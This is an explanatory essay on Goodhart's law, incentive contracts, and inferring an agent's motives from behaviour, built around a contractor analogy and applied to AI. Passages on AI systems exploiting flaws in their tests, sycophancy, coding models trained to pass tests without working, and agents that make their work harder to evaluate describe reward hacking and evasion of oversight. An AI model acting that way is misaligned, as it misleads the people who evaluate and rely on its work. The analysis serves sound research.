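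Regressional Goodhart arises from selection alone, because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players by height and gets tall players who are, on average, worse than their height would suggest. If ability and error follow normal distributions with equal variance, candidates who score 20 points above average are on average only 10 points above average in ability. Similarly, when an AI developer samples a hundred answers from a model and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest, some of that answer's lead is due to luck.

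When errors are normally distributed, selecting the candidate with the highest score still helps, because a higher score means a better candidate on average. This need not hold when very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the case where the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value. In that case, among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Selection can therefore do harm even if no candidate knows they are being scored.

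Extremal Goodhart, which also requires only selection, occurs when the search for high scores reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design speed, so its readings stop tracking wind damage. In AI, a developer may train a scorer on ordinary answers and then search so widely that the top-rated output resembles nothing in the training data. Such failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones, because the measure may have worked well until the search reached that region.

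Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, but it doesn't require an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the grade book breaks the link between grades and learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example involving a reward model, which scores another model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. If the developer had only chosen among existing answers, Manheim and Garrabrant would class the same mistake as regressional or extremal Goodhart.

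Adversarial Goodhart is the variant that does need an agent. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed the snakes. "Adversarial" is a rather strong word for this, since the breeders wanted the money, as the mechanics at Sears did, and the reward itself gave them a reason to breed snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, and the agents in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also fit this category. They distinguish these cases from those in which the agent already has a goal the principal doesn't know about and uses the measure to advance it. Pell, the contractor who copied the gate code, is closer to that description.

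In AI, adversarial Goodhart means that a system actively manipulates whatever scores it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it tested in 2022 as too weak for this to be expected, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. AI systems have since exploited flaws in the tests used to score them.

### When optimizing a partial goal destroys value

In Baker's model, a principal who knows f and g can always avoid a loss by lowering α, if necessary to zero. A developer who gives an AI system a fixed objective and lets it optimize without limit can't make this kind of adjustment. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such a developer would be better off with no system at all.

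In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy. Their first theorem shows that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could use any resources left there to increase an attribute in the proxy. The robot has no reason to stop earlier, unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who stopped cutting back on thinking skills at the point where she was happy to teach them unpaid.

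This may still be a good outcome if the omitted attributes can't fall far. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the human's loss can be as large as one likes:

- Whatever level of welfare the human names, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded set (and a closed one), so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

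The first condition holds, for instance, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less and less to the human's welfare relative to the resources it uses. This assumes that the attributes contribute separately to welfare and resource use, and that each additional unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Total welfare is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6 (invented values), for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, it may reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, where total welfare is at its maximum of 20 and the objective has risen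 from 4 to 10. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero. The objective is then at its maximum of 14.1, while total welfare has fallen to 14.1, below where it started. The loss is modest here because the limit applies to squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them for revenue and engagement.

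This system would have been beneficial if someone had stopped it early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked at letting the human revise the objective as conditions change. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, the human can keep improving matters by always including the attributes that currently matter most. Another remedy is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard in practice because the designers would have to protect things they had not thought to list.

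### Wang and Huang's distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026) made a more recent attempt to apply the multitask model to AI, meant to yield predictions for each aspect of a system's work. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, they argued that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its principal wants, is unavoidable under any limited evaluation. They began with four axioms: the quality of an output has at least two dimensions, the evaluation does not cover all of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide. They added a fifth axiom for agents that use several tools.

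They also assume that the agent acts as if it gave each dimension an effective weight. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, this is

λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

where the true weight is what the dimension is worth to the principal. For a dimension the evaluation misses, only the second term remains. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the agent pursues the score instead of the principal's aims. The distortion index of a dimension is its effective weight divided by its true weight. All the missed dimensions have an index of 1 − λ, which is the lowest.

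The main result is that the agent puts less effort into missed dimensions than the principal would choose. The proof is by contradiction. An agent with a fixed budget of effort divides it so that one more unit would bring the same return in every dimension, measured by the effective weights. The ideal division equalizes returns measured by the true weights. Now suppose the agent gave a missed dimension more than its ideal effort. Because effort has diminishing returns and this dimension has the lowest index, the return on one more unit would be so low that the agent would also put more than the ideal effort into every other dimension. The total would then exceed the budget.

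The argument is sound when every dimension gets some effort. If the ideal and actual divisions both put the whole budget into one measured task, they coincide and the principal loses nothing. More importantly, the result depends less on the axioms than on the formula for effective weights, which gives unmeasured dimensions no reward. The second axiom allows a one-dimensional evaluation of a many-dimensional output, such as a single score that adds up every dimension at its true weight. An agent that maximized this score would do what the principal wanted. In Baker's terms, g would point the same way as f. Such a score is hard to build for most jobs because its direction is hard to get right, not because it has only one dimension.

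Wang and Huang then drew a corollary for cases where effort is equally productive in every dimension. If a measured dimension has an index above 1, they concluded, the agent puts too much effort into it. This is false, as a case with three tasks shows. Let each task's output be √e, where e is the effort on it, let all three true weights be 1, and set λ at 0.5. The agent's best division gives each task effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight:

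| Task | Reward weight | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 33.3% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | not evaluated | 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.9% |

Task 2 has an index of 1.1 but gets less than a seventh of the effort it should. When the effort budget is fixed, comparing each index with 1 doesn't show which tasks get too much effort. Task 1 is so attractive that it raises the return the agent requires on the last unit of effort to 2.97 times the ideal level, so only a task with an index above 2.97 gets more effort than it should. A measured dimension with an index below 1 can also get too much effort. With effective weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, the first task gets 62 percent of the effort instead of a third.

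The index is still somewhat useful for comparing dimensions. The dimension with the highest index always gets more than its ideal effort, and the one with the lowest always gets less, again provided that every dimension gets some. This is enough to support Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy, in which a model has two dimensions, accuracy and user satisfaction, and the reward overweights satisfaction. But their account of needlessly long answers relies only on length having an index above 1, which does not establish that length gets too much effort. A developer who used the index as they propose could see 1.1 for code security, for example, and start guarding against too much of it when the system was putting too little effort into it.

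In Wang and Huang's second proposition, each tool an agent has adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give at least 5,050. An evaluation team that could check five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The arithmetic shows why checking each interaction separately becomes impractical. It doesn't establish how much harm results, because many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter to the principal.

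They also conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing more of it. In their model, this shift requires only that the agent have more effort to spend, with no change in what it wants.

### More code than finished software

Coding activity is easy to count, and AI tools have raised it sharply. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. They measured activity in commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

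These gains shrank sharply at later stages of production, down to software releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the gap to weak links in production. People still have to do parts of the work that AI does not before a company can release a program, and faster coding gives them more of that work to do. The researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means a 10 percent fall in the relative cost of AI effort would raise its use relative to human effort by only about 2.5 percent.

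A customer who paid for coding tools by the commit would therefore pay for much activity that never reached a user. The gap may narrow as companies reorganize their work, and some commits may improve software in ways that releases and usage do not capture. But the researchers' explanation does not assume that developers or AI systems pad the count or want anything besides finished software. The mechanics at Sears did game their measure, but even they needed no motive beyond the commission they were offered.

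## What a good result reveals about motive

The padded bills at Sears did not show how the mechanics would have behaved on a salary. Good results can be just as ambiguous. Pell and Novak both finished their houses on May 22, and a neighbor who knew only the date could not tell their motives apart.

A result is evidence about motive only if agents with different motives would produce it with different probability. Consider an owner deciding whether to leave her contractor the keys. Call a contractor acquisitive if he has a goal like Pell's, and directed if he works like Novak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

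odds after the result = odds before × P(result | acquisitive) / P(result | directed)

P(result | acquisitive) is the probability that an acquisitive contractor would produce the result. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the owner starts with a 10 percent suspicion (odds of 1 to 9) that her contractor is acquisitive, and that both kinds of contractor finish 80 percent of their jobs on time. After one success the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. After twenty successes the ratio is 0.8²⁰/0.8²⁰, which is still 1, so her suspicion should remain at 10 percent despite the contractor's excellent record.

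The same reasoning applies in the contractor's favor. Finishing on time is not evidence that he is like Pell, because a man like Novak would have finished on time too. Her suspicion should rise only if acquisitive contractors succeed more often than directed ones, perhaps because they try harder to win the next job. If acquisitive contractors finish on time 90 percent of the time and directed contractors 80 percent, ten successes in a row raise her suspicion from 10 to 27 percent. If the two rates are swapped, the same record lowers it to about 3 percent.

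Success is also evidence of ability, and ability may be correlated with motive. Suppose 80 percent of acquisitive contractors are able but only 50 percent of directed ones, and that able contractors finish on time 90 percent of the time and others 30 percent of the time. One success raises the owner's estimate of the probability that her contractor is acquisitive from 10 to 13 percent. Further successes make her nearly certain that he is able, but they can't raise her estimate above 15 percent, because that is the share of able contractors who are acquisitive.

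### How pay obscures care

The owner in these examples knows how often each kind of contractor succeeds. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) derived a similar inference from the agents' own choices. They argue that paying people for good deeds sometimes leads to fewer of them because pay makes it harder to tell why someone did the deed, which gives people who want to look generous less reason to do it.

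In their model, people differ in how much they care about the task, va, and in how much they value money, vy. Each person chooses the effort e at which a little more would cost as much as it brings:

ke = va + αvy + r

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, and r now stands for what a little more effort adds to the person's reputation. An observer who knows k, α and r can work out the sum va + αvy from the person's effort, but she cannot tell whether a high sum comes from care or from a taste for money.

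If the two traits are independent and normally distributed, her best estimate of the person's care is

average care + w × (observed sum − average sum), with w = σa² / (σa² + α²σy²)

where σa² and σy² are the variances of care and of taste for reward across people. The weight w is the share of the variation in effort that comes from differences in care. When the two variances are equal, it falls quickly as pay gets stronger:

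| Incentive strength (α) | Weight on effort as a sign of care (w) | Variance left in care | Variance left in taste for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |

Suppose average care is 4 and a worker's sum is 2 above the average for his pay rate. The observer should estimate his care at 6 if he gets no incentive pay, at 5 if α is 1, and at 4.4 if α is 2. Watching him for another year at α = 2 would not help, because she would learn the same sum from his effort again.

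The last column matters to an owner worried about Pell. Strong pay makes it harder to tell how much a contractor cares about the house, but easier to tell how much he wants money. That isn't enough to detect an acquisitive goal, since Novak may value his bonus as highly as Pell does and want nothing beyond it.

The formula assumes that everyone finds the work equally hard and cares equally about reputation. If some people find the work easier, an observer may mistake their skill for care. When Bénabou and Tirole let concern for reputation vary, the variation added another term to the denominator of w. Publicity makes that term larger, because people who want admiration respond most to an audience. Once good deeds are very visible, making them eight times as visible cuts w to a quarter of its value and only doubles the extra effort people make for appearances.

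An agent might try to remove the doubt by refusing the bonus. Bénabou and Tirole showed that everyone may accept it, even when a refusal would be public. In their example, some people don't care about their image and always take the money, while others care almost entirely about their image. If only the second group refused, a refusal would mark a person as concerned with appearances, so the second group takes the money too and blends in with the first.

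An experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite fits their account. Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent for about $7, and 53 percent when they could give the money to charity. The figures for men were 28, 37 and 33 percent. The model predicts this pattern if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assume. The experiment supports the formula only indirectly, because it measured how many people agreed to give blood, not what anyone concluded about their motives.

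An observer can sometimes infer motive even when pay is strong. If people differ little in their taste for reward, σy² is small and w stays near 1 at any ordinary pay rate. An observer who sees the same person at two pay rates can also solve for both traits. For example, a worker whose sum is 9 at α = 1 and 13 at α = 2 must have a taste for reward of 4 and care of 5.

Effort also remains a good guide to care when the people who want money most also care most. With equal variances, α = 2 and a correlation of 0.8 between the traits, observing effort leaves only 18 percent of the variance in care unexplained, compared with 80 percent when the traits are independent. But with a correlation of −0.8, w is negative. The hardest workers are then mostly people who want money and care less than average about the task, so extra effort suggests less care.

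### The contractor's unpaid choices

When α is zero, w is 1, and pay is no longer an alternative to care as an explanation of effort. This is the case for a remodeler paid a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof that a fixed wage is best assumes that he is indifferent to how he divides his hours, which few real contractors are. Under that assumption, how he divides them shows what the owner asked for and nothing about his own tastes.

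Suppose instead that an hour spent on speed is worth p1 dollars to the contractor himself, an hour spent on care is worth p2, and an hour on projects of his own, such as wiring that only he can service, is worth p3. On a fixed wage he chooses his hours to maximize

p1t1 + p2t2 + p3t3 − C(t1 + t2 + t3)

An hour takes the agent the same effort on any activity, so he spends all his time on the one with the highest p. A preference worth one dollar an hour is enough to determine his choice, so the fixed wage's guarantee no longer holds.

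If he likes to hurry (p1 = 1 and the others are zero), he takes no care and the job is worthless, just as it was under a bonus for speed. The owner would do better to charge him a dollar for each hour's worth of progress, which would make him indifferent again. If he likes careful work (p2 = 1), he ignores the schedule, and a one-dollar bonus would correct that if delay matters enough to her. In both cases, she has to know his tastes to write the right contract.

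If he prefers his own projects (p3 = 1), no payment based on the completion date will help. He keeps working on the wiring if the bonus is less than a dollar and switches to speed if it is larger. Neither bonus gives him a reason to spend an hour on care. The owner must forbid the wiring or hire someone else.

A real contractor would shift only some of his hours toward what he likes, but even a partial shift makes his unpaid choices informative. Those choices don't affect his pay, so they depend on what he wants and how much trouble each option is.

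Suppose 95 percent of directed contractors would delete the gate code at the end of the job, but only 40 percent of acquisitive ones would. Twenty early finishes left the owner's suspicion at 10 percent. If she discovers that her contractor kept the code, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12, and her suspicion rises to 57 percent. If she finds that he deleted it, her suspicion falls to 4.5 percent.

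Some choices that look unpaid bring a reward later. If the contractor expects the owner to check his phone and then recommend him to her friends, deleting the code earns him work, and the r in Bénabou and Tirole's equation is no longer zero. The best evidence comes from choices that he expects no one to check or reward, which the owner is also least likely to see. The hidden inspectors in the Fujian factories did see such choices and found few defects before the bonus began. Many of the workers probably took some care for its own sake, though perhaps careful work was no harder for them than careless work.

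The choice also has to be relevant to the motive in question. Pell may seal the window frames very well because he enjoys good work, and still copy the gate code.

### One behavior, many goals

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the policy, or rule of behavior, that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

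This set always has many members. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), noted that it includes a constant reward, which fits any behavior because it makes every policy equally good. It also includes every rescaling of a reward function that fits, but this is harmless because an agent that values everything twice as much behaves the same way everywhere. Goals that lead to the same behavior in one setting and different behavior in another are a more serious problem. For example, a contractor who wants to build good houses and one who wants the trust that good houses earn may have taken identical steps on every job so far.

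Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even if the observer has an unlimited amount of data and the environment never changes:

| What the observer has | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
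| The course that an optimal agent actually takes | The same, and most of what concerns situations the agent never enters |
| The choices of an agent that errs at random, and less often when an error costs more | When the reward arrives along the way, and how it divides among the possible outcomes of one action |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behavior | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
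| The same comparisons with random errors of a known kind | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |

Comparisons with random errors are more informative than comparisons without errors, because a judge who errs at random confuses two options more often when their values are close. An observer can therefore use the frequency of errors to infer how far apart the values are, but only if the observer has the right model of the errors.

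The second row describes the owner's position. She has seen her contractor's work only on jobs that didn't include a month alone in the house. If he could not have had that opportunity before, she can't rule out from his record that he would value it highly. If he could have arranged it and didn't, she can conclude only that it was not worth the trouble to him.

When the consequences of an action change, goals that used to produce the same behavior can produce different behavior. Suppose that taking a job leads with equal chance to prompt payment or to a month alone in an empty house. One contractor values the payment at 10 and the empty house at 0, while another has the opposite values. Each expects 5, so they accept and refuse the same jobs. If the job then starts leading to the empty house every time, it is worth 0 to the first contractor and 10 to the second. Skalse and colleagues proved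 more generally that wherever an action's consequences change, a reward function that perfectly fits the old behavior can give the action any value. The proof requires that reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

Variety in the data reduces the ambiguity, just as a second pay rate did for Bénabou and Tirole's worker. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can place an optimal agent in any environment needs only a few environments to learn its reward function, up to rescaling. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that partly randomize their choices in a known way. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors (how much it values the future), can be enough to recover its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability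 from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a set of observations is enough.

These results require an agent that pursues the same goal in every environment and an observer who knows how it chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that a reward function inferred from an agent that discounts the future in one way can be too ambiguous to predict behavior under another kind of discounting. This is a worst-case result, and there may be less ambiguity in typical environments.

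A principal may not need to know an agent's goal exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that if an AI system is competent and acts optimally, its past behavior narrows its possible actions in a new environment to a range. This is good enough as long as the principal could accept every action in that range.

### Separating goals from competence

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described a policy as the output of a planner, which is any procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behavior. Their first theorem states that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever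 the reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior cannot settle even whether the agent wants a result or wants to avoid it. Behavior that fits an agent skillfully pursuing a reward also fits an agent with the opposite reward that gets every decision backwards, and the second explanation is about as simple as the first. Pell may want money and be good at getting it, or he may hate money and be wrong at every step about how to avoid it. Watching him in more settings would not show which is true.

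Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that any account of human motives that people would find reasonable is more complicated than certain empty accounts, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and merely follows its policy. This part of their argument is weaker. Their reasons are qualitative, mainly that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple theory of them, but even a very intricate account can be the simplest one that generates the behavior. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

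People still judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. The homeowner's main assumption is that her contractor is competent. If he is experienced and finishes early, she can fairly assume that he meant to. If his windows leak, she can't tell from the leak alone whether he lacked the skill or did not care.

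Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various biases and found that flawed planning can help an observer infer an agent's reward. In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether she prefers high or low speed. An observer can infer a short-sighted driver's preference, because one who prefers high speed starts to pass on the right, while one who prefers low speed merges and stays in the lane.

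Chan and colleagues tested several biases in small random environments. All but one, which distorts how people value gains and losses, could make inference more accurate than it was with a rational agent, provided the observer had enough data and a correct model of the bias. If she treated a systematically biased agent as one that only makes random errors, her conclusions could be less accurate than her initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength still helped. This result does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the observer must already know about the bias before she interprets the behavior.

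The example suggests that good planning can make an agent's motives harder to infer. If Pell were impatient, he would have drawn on the lumber-yard credit in the first week, and the owner would have found out. If he is patient, he leaves the account alone until the house is finished, and his use of it looks much like Novak's.

An observer of a language model often knows neither its goals nor its beliefs. Someone who knows that a dog wants food can work out from its movements where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals, if it has any, are in dispute, so this method has no established goal to start from. A model that only converses also offers no actions to compare with its statements. A coding agent may provide better evidence because it can act in ways that contradict what it said.

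More data of the same kind may still not reveal an agent's motives. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested how well neural networks could infer the motivations and belief systems of language-model agents from their actions. For one type of network, accuracy on belief systems leveled off at 24 percent, and a larger network did no better. Wealth-driven agents consistently put resources first, but an agent that helped another could be acting out of altruism, expecting something in return or trying to build a coalition.

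### When good results are enough

In many cases, an owner who is paying for a house doesn't need to know the contractor's motives. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity does no harm provided that all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the principal's intended use. A single job comes close to meeting this condition if the owner can inspect it completely and the contractor controls nothing afterward.

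The result also has to cover everything the principal cares about. Bénabou and Tirole mention the argument that blood banks that do not pay donors get fewer donors with hepatitis. A blood bank can easily count donations, but it relies partly on donors' honesty about their health, and people who care about the patients find it easier to be honest. Motive therefore matters to the bank from the first donation, even if the arrangement never changes.

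More often, motive matters because circumstances change. The worker with care of 5 and taste for reward of 4 might have a colleague with care of 1 and taste for reward of 8. If k is 1 and reputation plays no part, both put in 9 units of effort at α = 1. If the employer ends the bonus, the first worker's effort falls to 5 and the colleague's to 1. If the employer doubles it, the first worker's effort rises to 13 and the colleague's to 17. An employer who judged them by their results at α = 1 would not have foreseen either difference.

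Giving an agent new options can matter more than changing his pay. Suppose leaving the contractor the keys would save the owner $1,000, but an acquisitive contractor with the keys would cost her $50,000. She should leave him the keys only if she puts the probability that he is acquisitive below 2 percent. At 10 percent the expected loss is $5,000, and early finishes will not reduce it if both kinds of contractor finish early equally often. Learning that he deleted the gate code lowers the probability to 4.5 percent, which is still too high. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower it to 1.9 percent, just under the threshold.

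The way an agent's work is checked can also change. Suppose a developer trains two coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. One model comes to aim at writing working programs and the other at passing tests, and both pass every test. A customer with no tests of his own can still expect the first model to try to write working programs, but the test results give him little reason to expect the same of the second.

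A principal can sometimes guard against these changes without learning anyone's motives. The owner could change the gate code when the job ends and tell the lumber yard to accept orders only with her signature. That would be far easier than finding out what Pell wants, and it would protect her even if an honest contractor's motives changed later. But she can guard only against risks she thinks of, and she may not think to ask who else can service the wiring.

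## Which people outcome-based pay attracts and keeps

The way the homeowner pays can also influence who bids for her next job. A large bonus for speed may attract different contractors than a fixed price would. Economists call this sorting, the effect of a pay scheme on who applies, who gets the job and who stays. Sorting begins before anyone has produced a result, so it can change the mix of motives among her contractors even if she never learns what any one of them wants.

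Economists disagree about whom outcome-based pay attracts. Some predict that it attracts able people, because they expect to earn the most from it. Others predict that it attracts people who mainly want money and puts off those who care about the work. Both effects can occur at once. To measure either, a researcher has to separate sorting from effort, because the bonus that attracts new people also changes how everyone works.

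### Who stayed at Safelite

Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, separated the effect of pay on workers' output from its effect on who works at the company. The study followed individual installers at Safelite, an auto glass company, as it switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Under hourly wages, a fast installer earned no more than a slow one, so the fastest had reason to look for other jobs. The piece rate paid about $20 a window, with a guarantee of roughly $11 an hour. Slow workers could fall back on the guarantee, while fast ones could earn much more. Lazear therefore predicted that the company's range of ability would extend higher at the top and stay about the same at the bottom.

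Lazear's data covered 3,707 Safelite installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both hourly wages and piece rates. Piece rates raised the logarithm of output by 0.36 when he compared all workers, and by 0.20 when he compared each worker only with himself. He read these as gains of 36 and 20 percent, but the exact conversions are about 43 and 22 percent, and the first is close to the 44 percent he later published. The smaller gain is the effect on effort. The difference between the two gains comes from changes in who worked there, plus any effect of the order in which Safelite moved people to piece rates.

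Turnover rose by about a fifth after the switch, and the rise was concentrated among less productive installers. Paid sick time fell by almost 60 percent, almost entirely because workers who often took sick leave left and were replaced by workers who seldom did. Individual workers took about as much sick leave as before.

Lazear had no measure of workers' motives apart from their behavior on the job. An installer who rarely calls in sick may be healthy, conscientious or keen to earn more, and piece rates would suit him in each case.

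### Why a mission can replace a bonus

In Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), some workers care whether the project succeeds, provided that they share the employer's mission. An invented clinic shows how the model works. A successful health project is worth $60,000 to the clinic. The worker chooses the probability of success, e, and the effort costs her 50e² thousand dollars. The clinic pays her a bonus b if the project succeeds, and she values success for its own sake at m, both in thousands of dollars. She chooses

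e = (b + m) / 100

A dollar of m has the same effect on her effort as a dollar of bonus, but it costs the clinic nothing. The clinic's expected gain, before any fixed wage, is (60 − b)(b + m)/100. If she has no savings and no good alternative, the best bonus is

b = (60 − m) / 2

or zero if she values success more than the clinic does. A worker who wants only money gets a bonus of $30,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. One who values success at $20,000 gets a bonus of $20,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

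Among clinics like these, those with weaker bonuses get better results. Besley and Ghatak attribute this pattern entirely to selection. A larger bonus would make any given worker try harder, so the pattern doesn't show that bonuses discourage effort.

In the model, workers and employers then choose each other. A mission-driven worker gets no satisfaction from success at an ordinary firm, so she and a clinic that shares her mission can produce more together than either could with someone else. If she is working elsewhere, she and the clinic can agree on a contract that benefits both. The only stable arrangement is for mission-driven people to work for employers who share their mission.

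Competition from ordinary firms still pushes up the clinic's bonus. If those firms offer workers a deal worth $12,500 after the cost of effort, the clinic has to raise the mission-driven worker's bonus from $20,000 to $30,000, while someone who wants only money would require $50,000. Besley and Ghatak cite studies of American hospitals that fit this account. For-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals did. At nonprofit hospitals, top managers' pay followed economic performance more closely where managed care had increased competition.

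The model assumes that employers can see what each worker cares about. If they can't, a weak bonus can still deter workers who want only money from applying. Suppose both workers could get $5,000 elsewhere. A $20,000 bonus would be worth $8,000 to the mission-driven worker after accounting for effort, but only $2,000 to the worker who wants only money, so only the mission-driven worker would apply. At $35,000, both would apply. A clinic that can't identify mission-driven applicants may therefore do better with a weak bonus, as long as people who want only money have a better option elsewhere.

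### How competition for talent raises bonuses

Employers may also use strong bonuses to attract talent, at the expense of the unmeasured parts of the job. Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* (2016) combined this kind of screening with the multitask problem, in which pay for a measured task draws effort away from others. Their examples of unmeasured tasks included long-term investment, risk management and cooperation with colleagues.

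Suppose several banks compete for traders. They can measure the fees a trader brings in, but not how carefully she manages risk. A talented trader brings in $100,000 more than an ordinary one with the same effort, but the banks can't tell the two apart in advance, and talented traders are a minority. The best bonus rate for either kind is 50 percent of fees. At 75 percent, a trader neglects so much other work that the total value she produces falls by $25,000.

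Competition forces the banks to pay traders the full value of their work. If everyone's bonus rate were 50 percent, a talented trader would collect half of her extra $100,000 through the bonus, and the banks would bid up her salary by the other $50,000. But ordinary traders would then ask for the same contract, which no bank could afford to give them.

The banks respond by offering talented traders a higher bonus rate and a lower salary. At 75 percent, the bonus pays out $75,000 of the extra fees, leaving only $25,000 to add to salary. An ordinary trader who took this contract would gain that $25,000 but lose as much from neglecting other work, so she has no reason to take it. Talented traders do take it, which separates the two kinds at a cost of $25,000 per talented trader in neglected risk management and other work.

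According to Bénabou and Tirole, an employer without competitors makes incentives for less skilled workers too weak, because this lets it keep more of the gains from employing skilled ones. As competition increases, it first reduces this distortion and then makes bonuses for skilled workers excessive. Total welfare therefore rises and then falls, while inequality tends to rise throughout. A cap on bonuses can help, but it may create other distortions.

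No trader in this example is greedier than another. An ordinary trader on the same contract would neglect risk just as much, so we can't conclude from the highly paid traders' neglect that large bonuses attract selfish people.

### Teachers hired on one contract and paid on another

An experiment in Rwanda comes closest to testing whether pay for results attracts people who care less. In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) divided the hiring of primary teachers in six districts into 18 labor markets by district and subject area. They randomly assigned each market to advertise performance pay, a fixed wage or a mixture. The performance contract paid the top fifth of teachers a bonus of about 15 percent of a year's salary. Half of the score came from pupils' learning and half from the teacher's attendance,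 lesson planning and teaching practice. The fixed contract gave every teacher a fifth of that bonus, so the two contracts cost the same.

After schools had filled the posts, the researchers randomly assigned the 164 schools to performance pay or a fixed wage, so some teachers in each group of applicants got the contract they had not applied for. To avoid leaving anyone worse off, the researchers offered all recruits an extra payment for staying to the end of the year, and nobody refused the new terms. Differences between teachers who worked under the same contract but had answered different advertisements must come from sorting, while any effect of the contract among teachers who had answered the same advertisement must come from effort.

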